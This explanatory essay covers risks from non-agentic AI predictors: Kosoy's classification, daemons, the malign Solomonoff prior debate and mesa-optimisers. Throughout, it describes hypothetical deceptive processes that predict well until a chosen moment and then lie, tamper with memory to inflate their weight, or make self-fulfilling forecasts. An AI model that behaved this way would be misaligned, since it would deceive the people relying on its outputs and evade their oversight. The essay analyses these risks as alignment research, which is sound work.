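# Non-agentic predictors as a class of AI risk: daemons, self-fulfilling prophecies and incentives to mispredict

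## What are non-agentic predictors, and why treat them as a separate class of risk?

A non-agentic predictor is an AI system that learns to output probabilities or samples of what someone will observe, and isn't trained to bring anything about. Examples include weather models, programs that estimate tomorrow's share prices, and language models that have only been trained to predict what comes next in a document. Most writing on the dangers of AI concerns agents, which are systems that pursue goals in the world. But researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have also described ways in which predictors could go badly wrong, even though they seem harmless by comparison. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician in the field, gives predictors their own class when she sorts AI systems by attack vector, meaning a route by which something other than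 the designers' intention can gain control of a system's outputs.

### How a predictor learns and how it earns its score

Suppose a rain forecaster has just two hypotheses, each a complete candidate model that assigns probabilities to all future observations. The "wet" hypothesis gives every day an 80% chance of rain, and the "dry" one gives every day 30%. The forecaster's prior is the weight it gives each hypothesis before any data comes in, here 50% each. Its forecast is the weighted average, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55%.

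Then it rains. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to rain, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The wet hypothesis now has a weight of 0.40/0.55, about 73%, and the dry one has 27%. These new weights, called the posterior, give a 66% chance of rain the next day. After three rainy days in a row, the wet hypothesis has 95% of the weight.

Updating changes a hypothesis's weight based only on how well it predicted past data. If two hypotheses have made the same predictions every day so far, the ratio of their weights is still the one set by the prior, however much they disagree about tomorrow.

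A forecaster also needs a score. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Lower is better. Someone who said 70% loses 0.09 on a rainy day and 0.49 on a dry one. If the true chance of rain is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term measures how unpredictable the weather is and does not depend on p. The term before it is zero only when p equals q. So if the true chance is 70%, forecasting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21, while forecasting 50% or 90% gives 0.25. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability is optimal under it. Language models train on a different scoring rule, which is also proper: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came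 next.

The algebra assumes that q does not depend on p. That is a safe assumption for rain, but a forecast that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their deposits, making failure more likely.

### What an agent has that a predictor lacks

Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes an intelligent agent as a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans towards particular goals. The programme starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI updates on observations by Bayes' rule, as the rain forecaster does. Its prior is the Solomonoff prior, in which the hypotheses are computer programs and each extra bit of length roughly halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations start with more weight. AIXI also chooses the actions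 that maximise its expected utility, a number that measures how far it has reached its goals, and without this last part it would be only a predictor.

(No physical machine can run AIXI. A feasible system has to restrict itself to hypotheses that are cheap enough to simulate, and then, as Kosoy points out, it can no longer assume that the true environment is among them. The assumption that the true process *is* among the hypotheses has the name realizability, and many of the reassuring theorems about prediction lean on it.)

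Kosoy says that her programme deals with agents because the risks she cares about come from agentic behaviour, which combines sophisticated models with plans for unaligned goals. Systems designed to be non-agentic can still be dangerous because agency can arise in them anyway.

A daemon is a goal-directed process inside a predictor that its designers never intended and that can use the predictor's outputs for its own ends. Kosoy distinguishes two kinds, which Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, explains in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). A Cartesian daemon obeys the intended protocol of inputs and outputs and does damage only through what the system outputs, for instance by performing well in training and pursuing other goals after deployment. A non-Cartesian daemon breaks the protocol, for instance by exploiting a security hole or repeatedly accessing memory cells until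 neighbouring bits flip.

### The classes

Kosoy presents her scheme as possibly useful terminology and claims no novelty for it. Its main part runs from class II to class V.

| Class | What belongs in it | Kosoy's examples | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Systems that only ever receive synthetic data unrelated to the real world | Learning Go by self-play; proving random mathematical statements; predicting cells in the Game of Life; finding regularities in the output of random programs | Almost nothing |
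| III | Systems with no shift between training and deployment, and few possible outputs | Telling cat pictures from dog pictures, with training pictures perfectly representative of those in use | Non-Cartesian daemons |
| IV | Non-agentic systems with such a shift, or with many possible outputs | Imitating humans; predicting the stock market; generative language models | Both kinds of daemon, and attacks from counterfactuals |
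| V | Agentic systems | Trading in the stock market; optimising long-term advertising revenue; defending the world against unaligned AIs | Daemons, plus the system's own goal |

A system can be a pure predictor without belonging to class IV. Kosoy puts a program that predicts the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in class II. A daemon would need some information about the real world to pursue goals there, and the grid contains none. This protection fails if a bug lets real data leak in, or if the supposedly artificial data reveals something about the real world, as a video game with complex rules modelled on reality might.

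Kosoy later decided that even this was a little too generous, because a daemon might observe enough of the system's past actions to work out its source code, and from that infer something about the universe in which people wrote it. She thinks this attack is weaker than others and is unsure that source code holds enough information for it, but she renumbered the scheme so that class I contains systems that exclude it. These systems must have no direct access to their own code. They must also be too simple to reveal much, have no access to past actions, or have so few possible outputs that an attack would take many separate errors, each of which training would quickly penalise. Class 0 is for systems that rule out even a daemon that guesses what the universe is like from pure theory.

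With real data, the set of possible outputs starts to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a system produces a million outputs in training and a billion in use, and a Cartesian daemon inserts a harmful output at random, once in a hundred million. The designers would have about a 1% chance of seeing one in training, but around ten would appear in use. If the only possible outputs are "cat" and "dog", a single wrong one does little harm and gains the daemon next to nothing, but a single harmful page of text or computer code could be enough to do serious damage.

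A shift between training and deployment makes the daemon's job even easier, because it doesn't have to gamble. It can behave well while the inputs look like training and stop once they look like deployment, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. A stock-market predictor always gives a daemon this chance, because it learns from past prices and people use it to predict future ones.

Kosoy later added the attack from counterfactuals, which requires many possible outputs but no shift. If someone asks a predictor about a situation in which a hostile AI exists, an accurate answer reproduces what that AI would output.

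Class V systems have all of these problems, and Kosoy also calls them dangerous by default because the utility function they maximise differs from the human one. An advertising system that maximises revenue can do harm even if nothing subverts it. Unlike a predictor, which pursues a goal only if something has gone wrong, an agent pursues one from the start, and its designers may have specified that goal incorrectly.

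### Potential class and effective class

Each system has two positions on this scale. Its potential class reflects the attack vectors relevant to its general type of architecture, and its effective class reflects those that its specific design has failed to mitigate. Kosoy restates the whole problem of alignment as designing systems of potential class V, or at least IV, that are effectively class 0, or at least I or II.

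A predictor moves down the scale if its designers deal with Cartesian daemons. Kosoy suggests they could do this, for example, by carefully shaping the prior or the inductive bias (a learning system's built-in leaning towards some hypotheses over others) and adding some kind of confidence threshold or consensus algorithm. A consensus algorithm lets the predictor answer only as far as all its sufficiently weighted hypotheses agree. She doesn't say how far down the scale this moves the predictor, but Class III seems the natural reading, since non-Cartesian daemons would remain and need a separate defence. For those she mentions homomorphic cryptography, which lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted throughout.

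A predictor can also move up to effective class V, alongside the agents. According to Kosoy, this can happen when the design fails to avoid self-fulfilling prophecies or "incentives to mispredict at present to improve prediction in the future". A self-fulfilling prophecy is a forecast that comes true at least partly because someone made it. In both cases the system can improve its score through its output's effects on the world, as an agent does, and not only by describing the world well. This can happen without a daemon or any change to the architecture. The same network can move from class IV to class V when its forecasts are published instead of kept secret, provided that its training rewards the effects of publishing them.

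### Predicting the market and trading in it

Kosoy's two stock-market examples illustrate the difference between a non-agentic predictor and an agent. The predictor outputs probabilities for a share's price tomorrow, and its score depends on how much probability it gave to the actual price. The agent, a trader, outputs an order to buy or sell the share, and its score is the profit. Both could use the same internal model of the market.

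Now suppose that a false rumour would knock the price down to 80. A trading system that can bet on a fall and spread the rumour makes money by doing both. A predictor with its forecasts in the locked drawer gains nothing from the rumour. The best it can do is estimate how likely somebody else is to start one. This holds whether or not the predictor has good values, because its score doesn't reward moving the price.

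If the predictor has a large following, though, its announcement of 80 may be the rumour that makes investors sell. The price then drops, and the predictor scores well for a forecast it helped make true, without owning shares or placing an order. So the safety of a system that only outputs probabilities still depends on who reads them and whether their reaction affects its score.

### The awkward case of imitation

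An imitation learner predicts what a demonstrator (a person or another system) would do, and its predictions are then carried out as actions. For example, if the demonstrator is a human trader, the learner might take market data as input and output a 70% probability that the trader would buy, 20% that they would hold and 10% that they would sell. A small program then picks one of these actions at random with those probabilities and sends any order to the exchange.

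An onlooker could not tell this machine apart from a class V trading system. Kosoy still puts it in class IV because its training signal came from comparing the learner's predictions with the trader's actions, not from profit. Any apparent desire for money comes from the trader it learned to predict.

This is only partly reassuring. A learner that accurately imitates a dishonest trader will be dishonest too. Its orders also change the data it sees next, so small errors can cause a distribution shift by leading it into situations the trader never faced. And unlike a weather forecast, an imitation learner's predictions become actions without a person deciding whether to act on them, so a daemon that gained control of the predictions would immediately control the actions too.

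Researchers disagree about how worrying these risks are. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think all six are wrong. One of the six is a "Cartesian Demon Argument" that goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Hutter, who devised AIXI, does take the possibility of powerful AI seriously.

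Systems that only imitate people could still be capable enough to pose a risk. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests that imitation may be a much easier task than learning to pursue goals in the world directly. With enough computing power, a learner's hypotheses could include an accurate model of a human mind, while the world at large remained far too complicated for them. An algorithm that works only under realizability, meaning that the truth is among its hypotheses, could then learn to imitate a person and so acquire that person's ability to cope with a world it could never have modelled itself. Kosoy expected such a system to reach roughly human level and then stall for a while, though running it faster than a human thinks would still give some superhuman performance. Her example of an imitation learning algorithm was "GPT-n", OpenAI's series of language models.

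### Which systems of 2026 count

Base language models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not further trained as assistants, are predictors of this kind. They are scored only on the logarithm of the probability they assign to the text that actually follows. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that large language models can be understood as predictive models of the world, and that people could put them to powerful and safe use by conditioning them, which means carefully choosing the circumstances under which they predict. It also warns of potentially fatal problems when such a model ends up predicting the output of other AI systems.

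Weather models, models that assign probabilities to political or economic events, and market models that only forecast are also non-agentic predictors. If a firm connects its market model to a program that places orders, the combination is a trading system. Similarly, a base language model becomes an imitation learner when someone wraps it in software that executes the commands it writes.

The assistants and coding agents that most people know as "AI" in 2026 are largely outside the class, although they start from base models. Their developers then train them by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when they earn a reward, such as for a program that passes its tests. Suppose a base model gives a working solution to a programming problem a probability of 1%, because that is how often such a solution would follow in ordinary text. Reinforcement learning may raise this to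 90%. The new probability reflects what was rewarded rather than how often the solution would follow in ordinary text, so it is no longer a forecast. This makes the system an agent in the sense that matters for Kosoy's scheme.

Whether a system is a predictor depends on the training signal, not the training method. A model trained with reinforcement learning is still a predictor if the only penalty is the Brier loss of each forecast, at least as long as the forecasts don't affect the outcomes. It is less clear how much of the original predictor remains in an ordinary assistant. A commenter on the essay *why we should expect ruthless sociopath asi* notes that optimists would expect such systems to keep human-like goals, since they are built on a base of human imitation. If the optimists are right, the properties of the underlying predictor also matter for systems that are no longer predictors.

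Non-agentic predictors raise two problems. A daemon can take over a predictor from inside, for example through a malign hypothesis that predicts well until a chosen moment and then predicts whatever serves the daemon's ends. A forecast can also change the thing it forecasts, and then a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that the honest answer has the best expected score.

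## How can a system that only predicts be attacked by a daemon?

The best-known argument for daemons inside predictors is about an ideal predictor that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis. Paul Christiano made it in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, and Mark Xu expanded it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). They argue that some of these programs contain whole universes with intelligent inhabitants, who would predict our world accurately until it served them to give a false answer.

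The individual steps of this argument are harder to dismiss than its conclusion, which sounds absurd and which Christiano himself thinks is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.

### Every program is a hypothesis

The ideal predictor dates from the 1960s. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* credits the mathematician Ray Solomonoff with the idea of predicting sequences by Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. This mixture, which AIXI also uses, is called the Solomonoff prior or the universal prior.

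In Xu's version, the hypotheses are programs that run without input and print a string of symbols. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that would print it:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To predict the next bit after 0101, the predictor compares P(01010) with P(01011). Suppose the shortest program that alternates forever takes 20 bits, and the shortest that prints 0101 and then only ones takes 25. The first has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the second, so if we ignore all other programs, the predictor predicts 0 with 97% probability.

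Running time doesn't count at all. A program that runs for 10^100 steps can be shorter than one that stops after 48,113,927,506 steps, because the first number is easier to write down. This leads to a strange idea of what is simple. Xu considers four programs that could predict what a particular person types next:

1. Simulate the person and their surroundings.
2. Simulate the whole Earth.
3. Simulate our universe from the beginning of time, then pick out the person's typing.
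4. Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and read the typing from their simulation.

The third program could easily be shorter than the first two, since the early universe may have been much simpler than the Earth is now. An indirect program like the fourth can also be the shortest, even if the indirection looks pointless. Xu illustrates this with an invented programming language, python^10, in which programmers have to type every letter of code ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Ordinary Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. So the shortest way to write almost any python^10 program is to call exec on quoted ordinary Python. If python^10 had safety checks that Python lacked, the shortest programs would bypass them.

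### From simple universes to our predictor

The argument starts from the claim that a universe can be a very short program. Xu's example is the Game of Life, which programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern on an 8 × 8 grid and 2 bytes for a rule that reads off one cell at regular intervals. With the 6-byte version, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

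Xu then argues that intelligent life appears in some of these universes and gradually takes control of them, because evolution is simple enough to occur in many places. His 16-byte estimate looks weakest to me here, since nobody has shown that any 8 × 8 pattern leads to intelligent life. He cites a 10-cell pattern that can grow forever and a 12-cell pattern that can copy itself in a variant of the game, but both are far simpler than a civilisation.

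The inhabitants also need a motive. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can work out that their universe has weight in the Solomonoff prior, and that anyone who uses this prior to make decisions is partly relying on them. In Xu's example, someone uses the prior to decide which program to write and run next. The inhabitants could try to get that person to write a program that shares their values, or even one that contains them.

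Christiano later told this part as a story about an extremely old civilisation, in a reply to *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a critical post by Michael Cohen (of Cohen and Hutter). The civilisation discovers that a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with 22 states can reproduce all of its physics. It has simulated huge numbers of other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define a prior. Its inhabitants see nothing profound about Turing machines, so they take the discovery as a clue that they may exist inside somebody's calculation. They spend a tiny fraction of their resources trying to influence whoever is running the calculation, and they never find out whether it works.

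In the last step, the inhabitants gain control of the output channel. A program has to specify both a universe and which events in it to print. The inhabitants can't see this choice, but they can work out which ways of reading their universe take the fewest bits to describe, such as sampling a cell that was alive at the start. They then take over those places and use them to send predictions of our data.

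### Why the detour might be shorter

This matters only if the resulting program can compete with the honest hypothesis, which models the real source of the data. The honest hypothesis could also be long, because after describing our laws of physics it must specify which camera in the universe the data comes from and how that camera turns light into bits. Kosoy and others call this last part of a hypothesis a bridge rule.

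The simulators may need fewer bits for the equivalent of a bridge rule, because they care only about data that somebody will feed into a Solomonoff prior before making an important decision, not about every place in every universe. The version of the prior must also give the simulators' own universe a high weight. If only one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a suitable version, Xu estimates that the simulators can concentrate their predictions on those universes by the same factor, which gains them 20 to 30 bits. They gain another 10 bits if only one decision in a thousand is important. Christiano calls the first of these gains the anthropic update.

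As an invented example, suppose our physics takes 200 bits and the bridge rule 300, so the honest hypothesis takes 500. Suppose also that the simulators' universe and output channel take 150 bits, and that our camera makes up one part in 2^100 of what they choose to send. Singling out our camera then takes another 100 bits, so the malign hypothesis takes only 250 and gets far more weight. But if our camera makes up only one part in 2^400, the malign hypothesis takes 550 bits and the honest one gets far more weight. The whole argument depends on the real numbers, which nobody has calculated.

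### Two hypotheses with the same past

Suppose that there are only two hypotheses, one honest and one malign, and that they have assigned the same probabilities to everything so far. The ratio of their weights is then still the one set by the prior:

(malign weight) / (honest weight) = 2^(honest length − malign length).

The malign hypothesis has 1/1,025 of the total weight, or about 0.1%, if it is 10 bits longer, and about 99.9% if it is 10 bits shorter. The amount of data the predictor has seen doesn't change these shares.

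Suppose some engineers ask the predictor how likely an expert panel would be to judge a certain program safe to run after studying it for a year. The honest hypothesis gives 5%, while the malign one, whose predictions have been perfect until now, gives 99%.

| Length of the malign hypothesis | Its share of the weight | The predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer than the honest one | 0.1% | 5.1% |
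| The same | 50% | 52% |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | 98.9% |

So 20 bits, less than the length of three typed letters, separate a predictor that is barely affected from one that the daemon controls almost completely. (A real Solomonoff prior contains endless programs of both kinds, and what matters is the total weight on each side.)

More data is a good defence against a hypothesis that makes mistakes, but the simulators have no reason to make any before the moment they care about.

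### What the error bound leaves open

Solomonoff induction comes with a famous guarantee that might seem to rule all this out. The mixture gives any sequence of data at least as much probability as the honest hypothesis gives it, multiplied by the honest hypothesis's prior weight. If that hypothesis is L bits long, its weight is 2^(−L). Taking logarithms gives

total loss of the predictor ≤ total loss of the honest hypothesis + L bits,

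where the loss on each observation is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. The extra L bits stay the same however much data comes in. There is also a version for squared errors. For a sequence of zeros and ones, the expected sum of squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones is at most (ln 2/2) × L, even if the sequence goes on forever. For an honest hypothesis of 500 bits, that is about 173.

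John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, used this guarantee to challenge the malign-prior argument in a review of Xu's post. He pointed out that in the limit of large data, no computable method predicts better than the Solomonoff prior in any computable world, so a daemon can't distort the predictions for long without losing its influence. He argued that the problem must disappear with enough data before the first question, but added that nobody can know how much is enough.

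That last caveat matters because the theorem limits how much error occurs but not when it occurs. If the malign hypothesis in the earlier two-hypothesis predictor is 10 bits shorter, the honest one has a prior weight of 1/1,025, so the bound on the extra loss is log₂ 1,025, or about 10 bits. Suppose that one day the honest hypothesis is certain of the right answer and the malign one is certain of a wrong one. The predictor gives the right answer a probability of 1/1,025 and loses about 10 bits, which is the whole bound. The malign hypothesis's weight then drops to zero, and the predictor is perfect from then on. The theorem holds whether this happens on the fifth day or in the fiftieth year, even if the wrong answer was about whether to switch on a dangerous machine.

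The correction may also never come. In his reply to Wentworth, Christiano noted that nobody gets feedback on some important decisions. If malign agents can recognise those decisions, they can lie only about those and keep all their weight. In the expert panel example, the engineers might read "98.9%" and run the program straight away, so the panel never meets. Christiano agreed that the problem would be unimportant if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from any catastrophe.

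Wentworth also noted that the guarantee applies only to computable worlds. A world that contains a Solomonoff predictor, or reacts to its forecasts, isn't computable. He expects the daemon problem to disappear once theorists have a good account of predictors that are part of the world they predict. Christiano couldn't see how that would help, since a mathematical predictor designed to handle such worlds seems to contain the same malign hypotheses.

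### What kind of daemon this is

A malign hypothesis in the Solomonoff prior is a Cartesian daemon in Kosoy's sense, because it keeps to the intended protocol of inputs and outputs. It only supplies the predictor with a probability, which causes harm when somebody acts on it. The daemon doesn't need to plan an escape, have access to the hardware, or fool a human observer about its inner workings.

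The ideal predictor can't contain a non-Cartesian daemon, because a sum over programs has no memory chips to tamper with, but a real machine can. For example, a candidate model could make good forecasts and, while calculating them, also flip the bits that store the models' weights to give itself a weight of 99.9%. Bayesian updating doesn't prevent this, because it compares only the forecasts. Making the honest hypothesis shorter wouldn't help either, because this daemon doesn't need an advantage in the prior.

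(The word "Cartesian" comes up in a second sense in this debate. A Cartesian *predictor* has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, as if it were looking at the world from outside. That is why it needs bridge rules.)

Kosoy's weaker case, the daemon that works from source code, is also Cartesian. For example, in a program that learns Go by playing itself, a malign hypothesis could compare the moves from earlier games with the output of candidate programs until it found a match. That program's code might contain clues about the people who wrote it, such as how much computing power they had.

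Kosoy considers this daemon weaker because its prior probability isn't especially large compared with that of the true hypothesis. The simulators in the main argument may have an advantage because they may need far fewer bits to specify the bridge rule. A hypothesis that explains Go moves has no such advantage. By the arithmetic above, if it is 30 bits longer than the true hypothesis, it has about a billionth of the weight. Kosoy still calls its probability potentially "non-negligible".

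### Is the honest hypothesis shorter after all?

A natural objection is that a lying program must be longer than an honest one. Adding the instruction "after a certain date, give false answers" to an honest program makes it longer, and if the instruction takes 50 bits, the new program starts with less than a thousand-trillionth of the honest one's weight.

This is correct about programs of that kind, but Xu replies that the malign hypotheses in his argument contain no such instruction. The program specifies only a universe and an output channel, and the inhabitants come up with the plan themselves. They predict well at first and lie later, both to gain influence. Their treachery therefore adds nothing to the program's length, though the program still has to beat the honest one on everything else.

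Cohen had a better version of the objection. If concentrating on important decisions saves so many bits, then an honest program could include that shortcut directly, without relying on a civilisation to discover it and without any risk of treachery. Christiano had argued that such a program has to describe the prior inside itself, which takes many more bits than specifying a simple universe whose inhabitants work it out on their own. Cohen thought that the civilisation would also take many bits to specify once one counted all the unlikely choices it has to make. For example, Christiano assumed a 1% chance that the inhabitants pursue the project, which adds only 7 bits. Cohen replied that sensible agents don't decide at random to treat a minor goal as their only goal. He argued that after enough exceptions of this sort, the inhabitants' intelligence saves few bits or none.

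They also disagreed about the output channel. In Cohen's model, the simulated universe exists on a Turing machine's work tapes, and the machine never reads its output tape, so no experiment inside the universe can reveal which events end up in the output. He gave the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the inhabitants can't reduce however clever they are.

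Christiano accepted that the inhabitants couldn't know. But the honest hypothesis has a similar problem, because no simple output rule happens to read the data from one particular camera on Earth. The inhabitants can also send the same message through many channels at once, such as star-sized clumps of matter, the most energetic events in their universe, or a quadrillion cameras. They only have to match more of the possible output rules than one ordinary camera does. I think this answers the point about ignorance, since only the relative weights matter. It doesn't answer Cohen's complaint about the unlikely choices, and he and Christiano didn't reach agreement.

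Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument, but partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) because Solomonoff induction doesn't account for the possibility that it is running on a computer. Anything making inferences about our universe is also part of it, and a sensible prior would reflect this. The Solomonoff prior doesn't, and Wyeth thinks an attacker might be able to exploit this mistake. He still has many reservations about whether the attack would work. A commenter on his post is more sceptical, and expects the argument to fail at some obstacle when somebody tries to formalise it.

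### Would the simulators bother?

Influencing the prior would take a huge amount of work. The simulators would have to model other universes in enough detail to know who uses the prior, for what decisions and on what data. They could instead use that computing power for things they value in their own universe. Xu answers that the amount of work is fairly fixed, while there are many universes to influence. He concedes that it would grow if the decisions depended on precise historical details, which the simulators would then have to reproduce.

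They would also have rivals. If a hundred civilisations with different values tried to push the same decision in different directions, their efforts might cancel out, and they might all foresee this and decide not to try. But the weights fall exponentially with program length, so a single simple universe might dominate, and few civilisations would care about the same decision anyway. Xu adds that even a hundred equal rivals could each choose to act with a probability of 1%, which would give each about a hundredth of the possible benefit on average. In Christiano's version, they would strike bargains early in their history to avoid wasted effort.

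A more hopeful possibility is that nobody tries to manipulate the Solomonoff prior because nobody uses it. If we can see that it is dangerous, people in other universes can too, and they would avoid it. Xu notes that a single careless universe is enough to make manipulation worthwhile. A civilisation with enormous computing power might discover the prior and immediately start making decisions with a close approximation of it.

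These replies show that the project isn't obviously irrational. They're much less convincing as evidence that anyone would carry it out, because they rely on guesses about the preferences of beings we know nothing about. Kosoy has proposed the name metacosmology for a hypothetical field that would study which simple laws produce intelligent life, what that life tends to want and what resources it has. Xu answers that his argument requires only one suitable universe. That helps, but the universe still has to be simple enough to compete with the honest hypothesis.

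### Is it only the simulation argument?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument is roughly that if advanced civilisations run very many simulations of minds like ours, we are probably in one. The malign-prior argument looks like the same idea with computer programs added. David Matolcsi more or less agrees. He writes in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the part about Solomonoff induction contributes little, and that a more general argument can replace it.

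If so, this doesn't refute the argument and may make it apply more widely. Kosoy took a similar view in her review of Xu's post, which she illustrated with a story. A being wakes up inside a chalk circle with no memories, and seven wizards explain that they have summoned it to save their world. The being is clever and wants to help whoever summoned it, but it keeps wondering why it is itself and not one of the wizards, or a milkmaid in a nearby village. It works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would want to simulate exactly its point of view. It decides that these simulators are its true summoners, and serves them.

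The story doesn't involve a Solomonoff prior, and Kosoy says that the attack needs only a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the system's own observations, and enough reasoning power to do metacosmology. The attack also depends on who is reasoning. The hypothesis is convincing for the summoned being, because simulators would have a reason to choose that being, and much less convincing for the milkmaid. Bostrom's argument makes no such distinction, and it doesn't include the claim that the simulation will depart from reality at the moment when an important decision depends on it.

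Another commenter on Xu's post found all of this too strange to be persuasive, and was confident that no metacosmological argument could motivate him to stab his family. Kosoy replied that the commenter found this hard to imagine only because nobody knows any metacosmology yet, and that if the theory predicted the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain, a rational person would have to take it seriously. That seems fair, though Kosoy is conceding that the evidence doesn't exist today. The reply also implies that a predictor too weak to do metacosmology would be safe from this attack, but Kosoy thinks it would be very dangerous to rely on that, because a more capable system would lose the protection.

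### Limits on computing power

The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so its programs can simulate a billion years of history to predict one keystroke, which a real predictor can't do. The obvious response is to penalise running time as well as length, as the speed prior does by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that runs for 2^100 steps then gets a penalty of 100 extra bits. The penalty would be large for a program containing a civilisation that has to evolve, learn its own physics and simulate other universes before it makes its first useful prediction. It would also be large for an honest program that simulates our universe from the beginning of time, but not for a rough model of one person at a keyboard.

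*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a related worry that the attack works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. Otherwise the simulators, which are only a small part of what our predictor computes, can't work out what it will do. A reply in the discussion is that such gaps are very common, because there are almost always algorithms that solve the same problem with very different efficiency. This is a reason to expect a gap, but nobody has exhibited one for this case.

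It is also unclear whether the predictor has to run the simulators at all. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* questioned why a speed prior would fail, since even an abstract reasoner would seemingly have to simulate the aliens. Kosoy answers this kind of point by arguing that it wouldn't have to. People can predict roughly what a chess champion will do without simulating the champion's brain, and a predictor could likewise reason about what simulators would want and adjust its forecasts to match. This would take much less computation than simulating them, so she thinks the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful Cartesian system, including those with a speed prior.

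Christiano, who first raised the problem, is less worried. He told Kosoy that a system that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its resources terribly, because it should have been using that intelligence directly. He thought that only reasoning about such minds was also a bad sign, but a less serious one. Designers would want to avoid this situation even if daemons didn't exist, and he expects that in realistic cases they mostly will. Any machine that people can build will at most approximate Solomonoff induction, and the argument as Christiano and Xu first stated it doesn't establish which approximations have the problem.

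## Does the daemon argument apply to neural networks trained to predict?

A neural network doesn't hold a list of hypotheses, so the malign-prior argument doesn't directly apply to it. A daemon in a network would have to emerge from training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that this could happen. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that a network trained only to predict would probably stay harmless. They disagree about whether a system that can predict the world well can automatically plan in it too.

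### One set of weights

A neural network has a single set of adjustable numbers that determine its output, whereas the rain forecaster shifted weight between two hypotheses. Confusingly, these numbers are also called weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a tiny change in each number would change the loss, then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

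A minimal example is a model with one adjustable number, w, that forecasts rain with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0 the forecast is 50%. The loss on a rainy day is the negative natural logarithm of the forecast probability, so if it rains, the slope of the loss is −(1 − 0.5), or −0.5. With a step size of 1, gradient descent raises w to 0.5 and the forecast to 62%. A second rainy day raises w to 0.88 and the forecast to 71%. Neither update involves comparing rival forecasters. Language models are trained in essentially the same way, with billions of adjustable numbers.

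Daemons are harder to get from a neural network than from the Solomonoff prior, which contains malign hypotheses from the start. A network contains a daemon only if its weights happen to implement one, and gradient descent has to reach those weights through many small steps that mostly lower the loss.

But a daemon that did emerge would be harder to get rid of. When a malign hypothesis is certain of a wrong answer, Bayes' rule eliminates it immediately. Gradient descent changes a network only slightly after any single mistake, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. The change might not even help, because an update after a failed deception could improve the network's planning until its mistakes are no longer detectable. Developers also often freeze the weights before people start using a network, and then nothing corrects it.

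### How training for accuracy could produce an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is from the Greek for "below"). They prefer this term to "daemon", which they find misleading, and they use it for the network itself, not a small agent inside it.

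Why would training find such a thing? One reason is variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. Suppose a task comes in N versions that each need a completely different approach, and training has P bits to spend. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of its own searching costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest over all N versions. Each version then benefits from

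(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

The network can apply all of its x bits to whichever version it faces, so the last term isn't divided by N. If we invent some numbers, with P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², the best choices of x are:

| Versions of the task (N) | Best x | Bits per version from training | Bits per version from the network's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
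| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it shows only the direction of the effect. But predicting all the text on the internet is about as varied as a task can be.

Training that favours compact solutions might also find a general method for solving mazes, even if it only ever uses one maze, because the exact list of turns through a long maze can take more space to store than the method. For language models, the most important consideration is that people often plan. A network that predicts human writing has to reason about people who are pursuing goals, and it could use the same computations to pursue goals itself.

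There are also reasons to doubt that the argument applies. Half a search algorithm may be useless, in which case no series of small improvements leads to a whole one. Searching takes time, and a limit on running time favours rules of thumb that training has worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues, who write mainly about reinforcement learning, think a search for the shortest program is more likely to produce an optimiser than realistic training is. So their argument is strongest for something like the Solomonoff prior and weaker for the networks that people build. They describe their work as "still only speculative".

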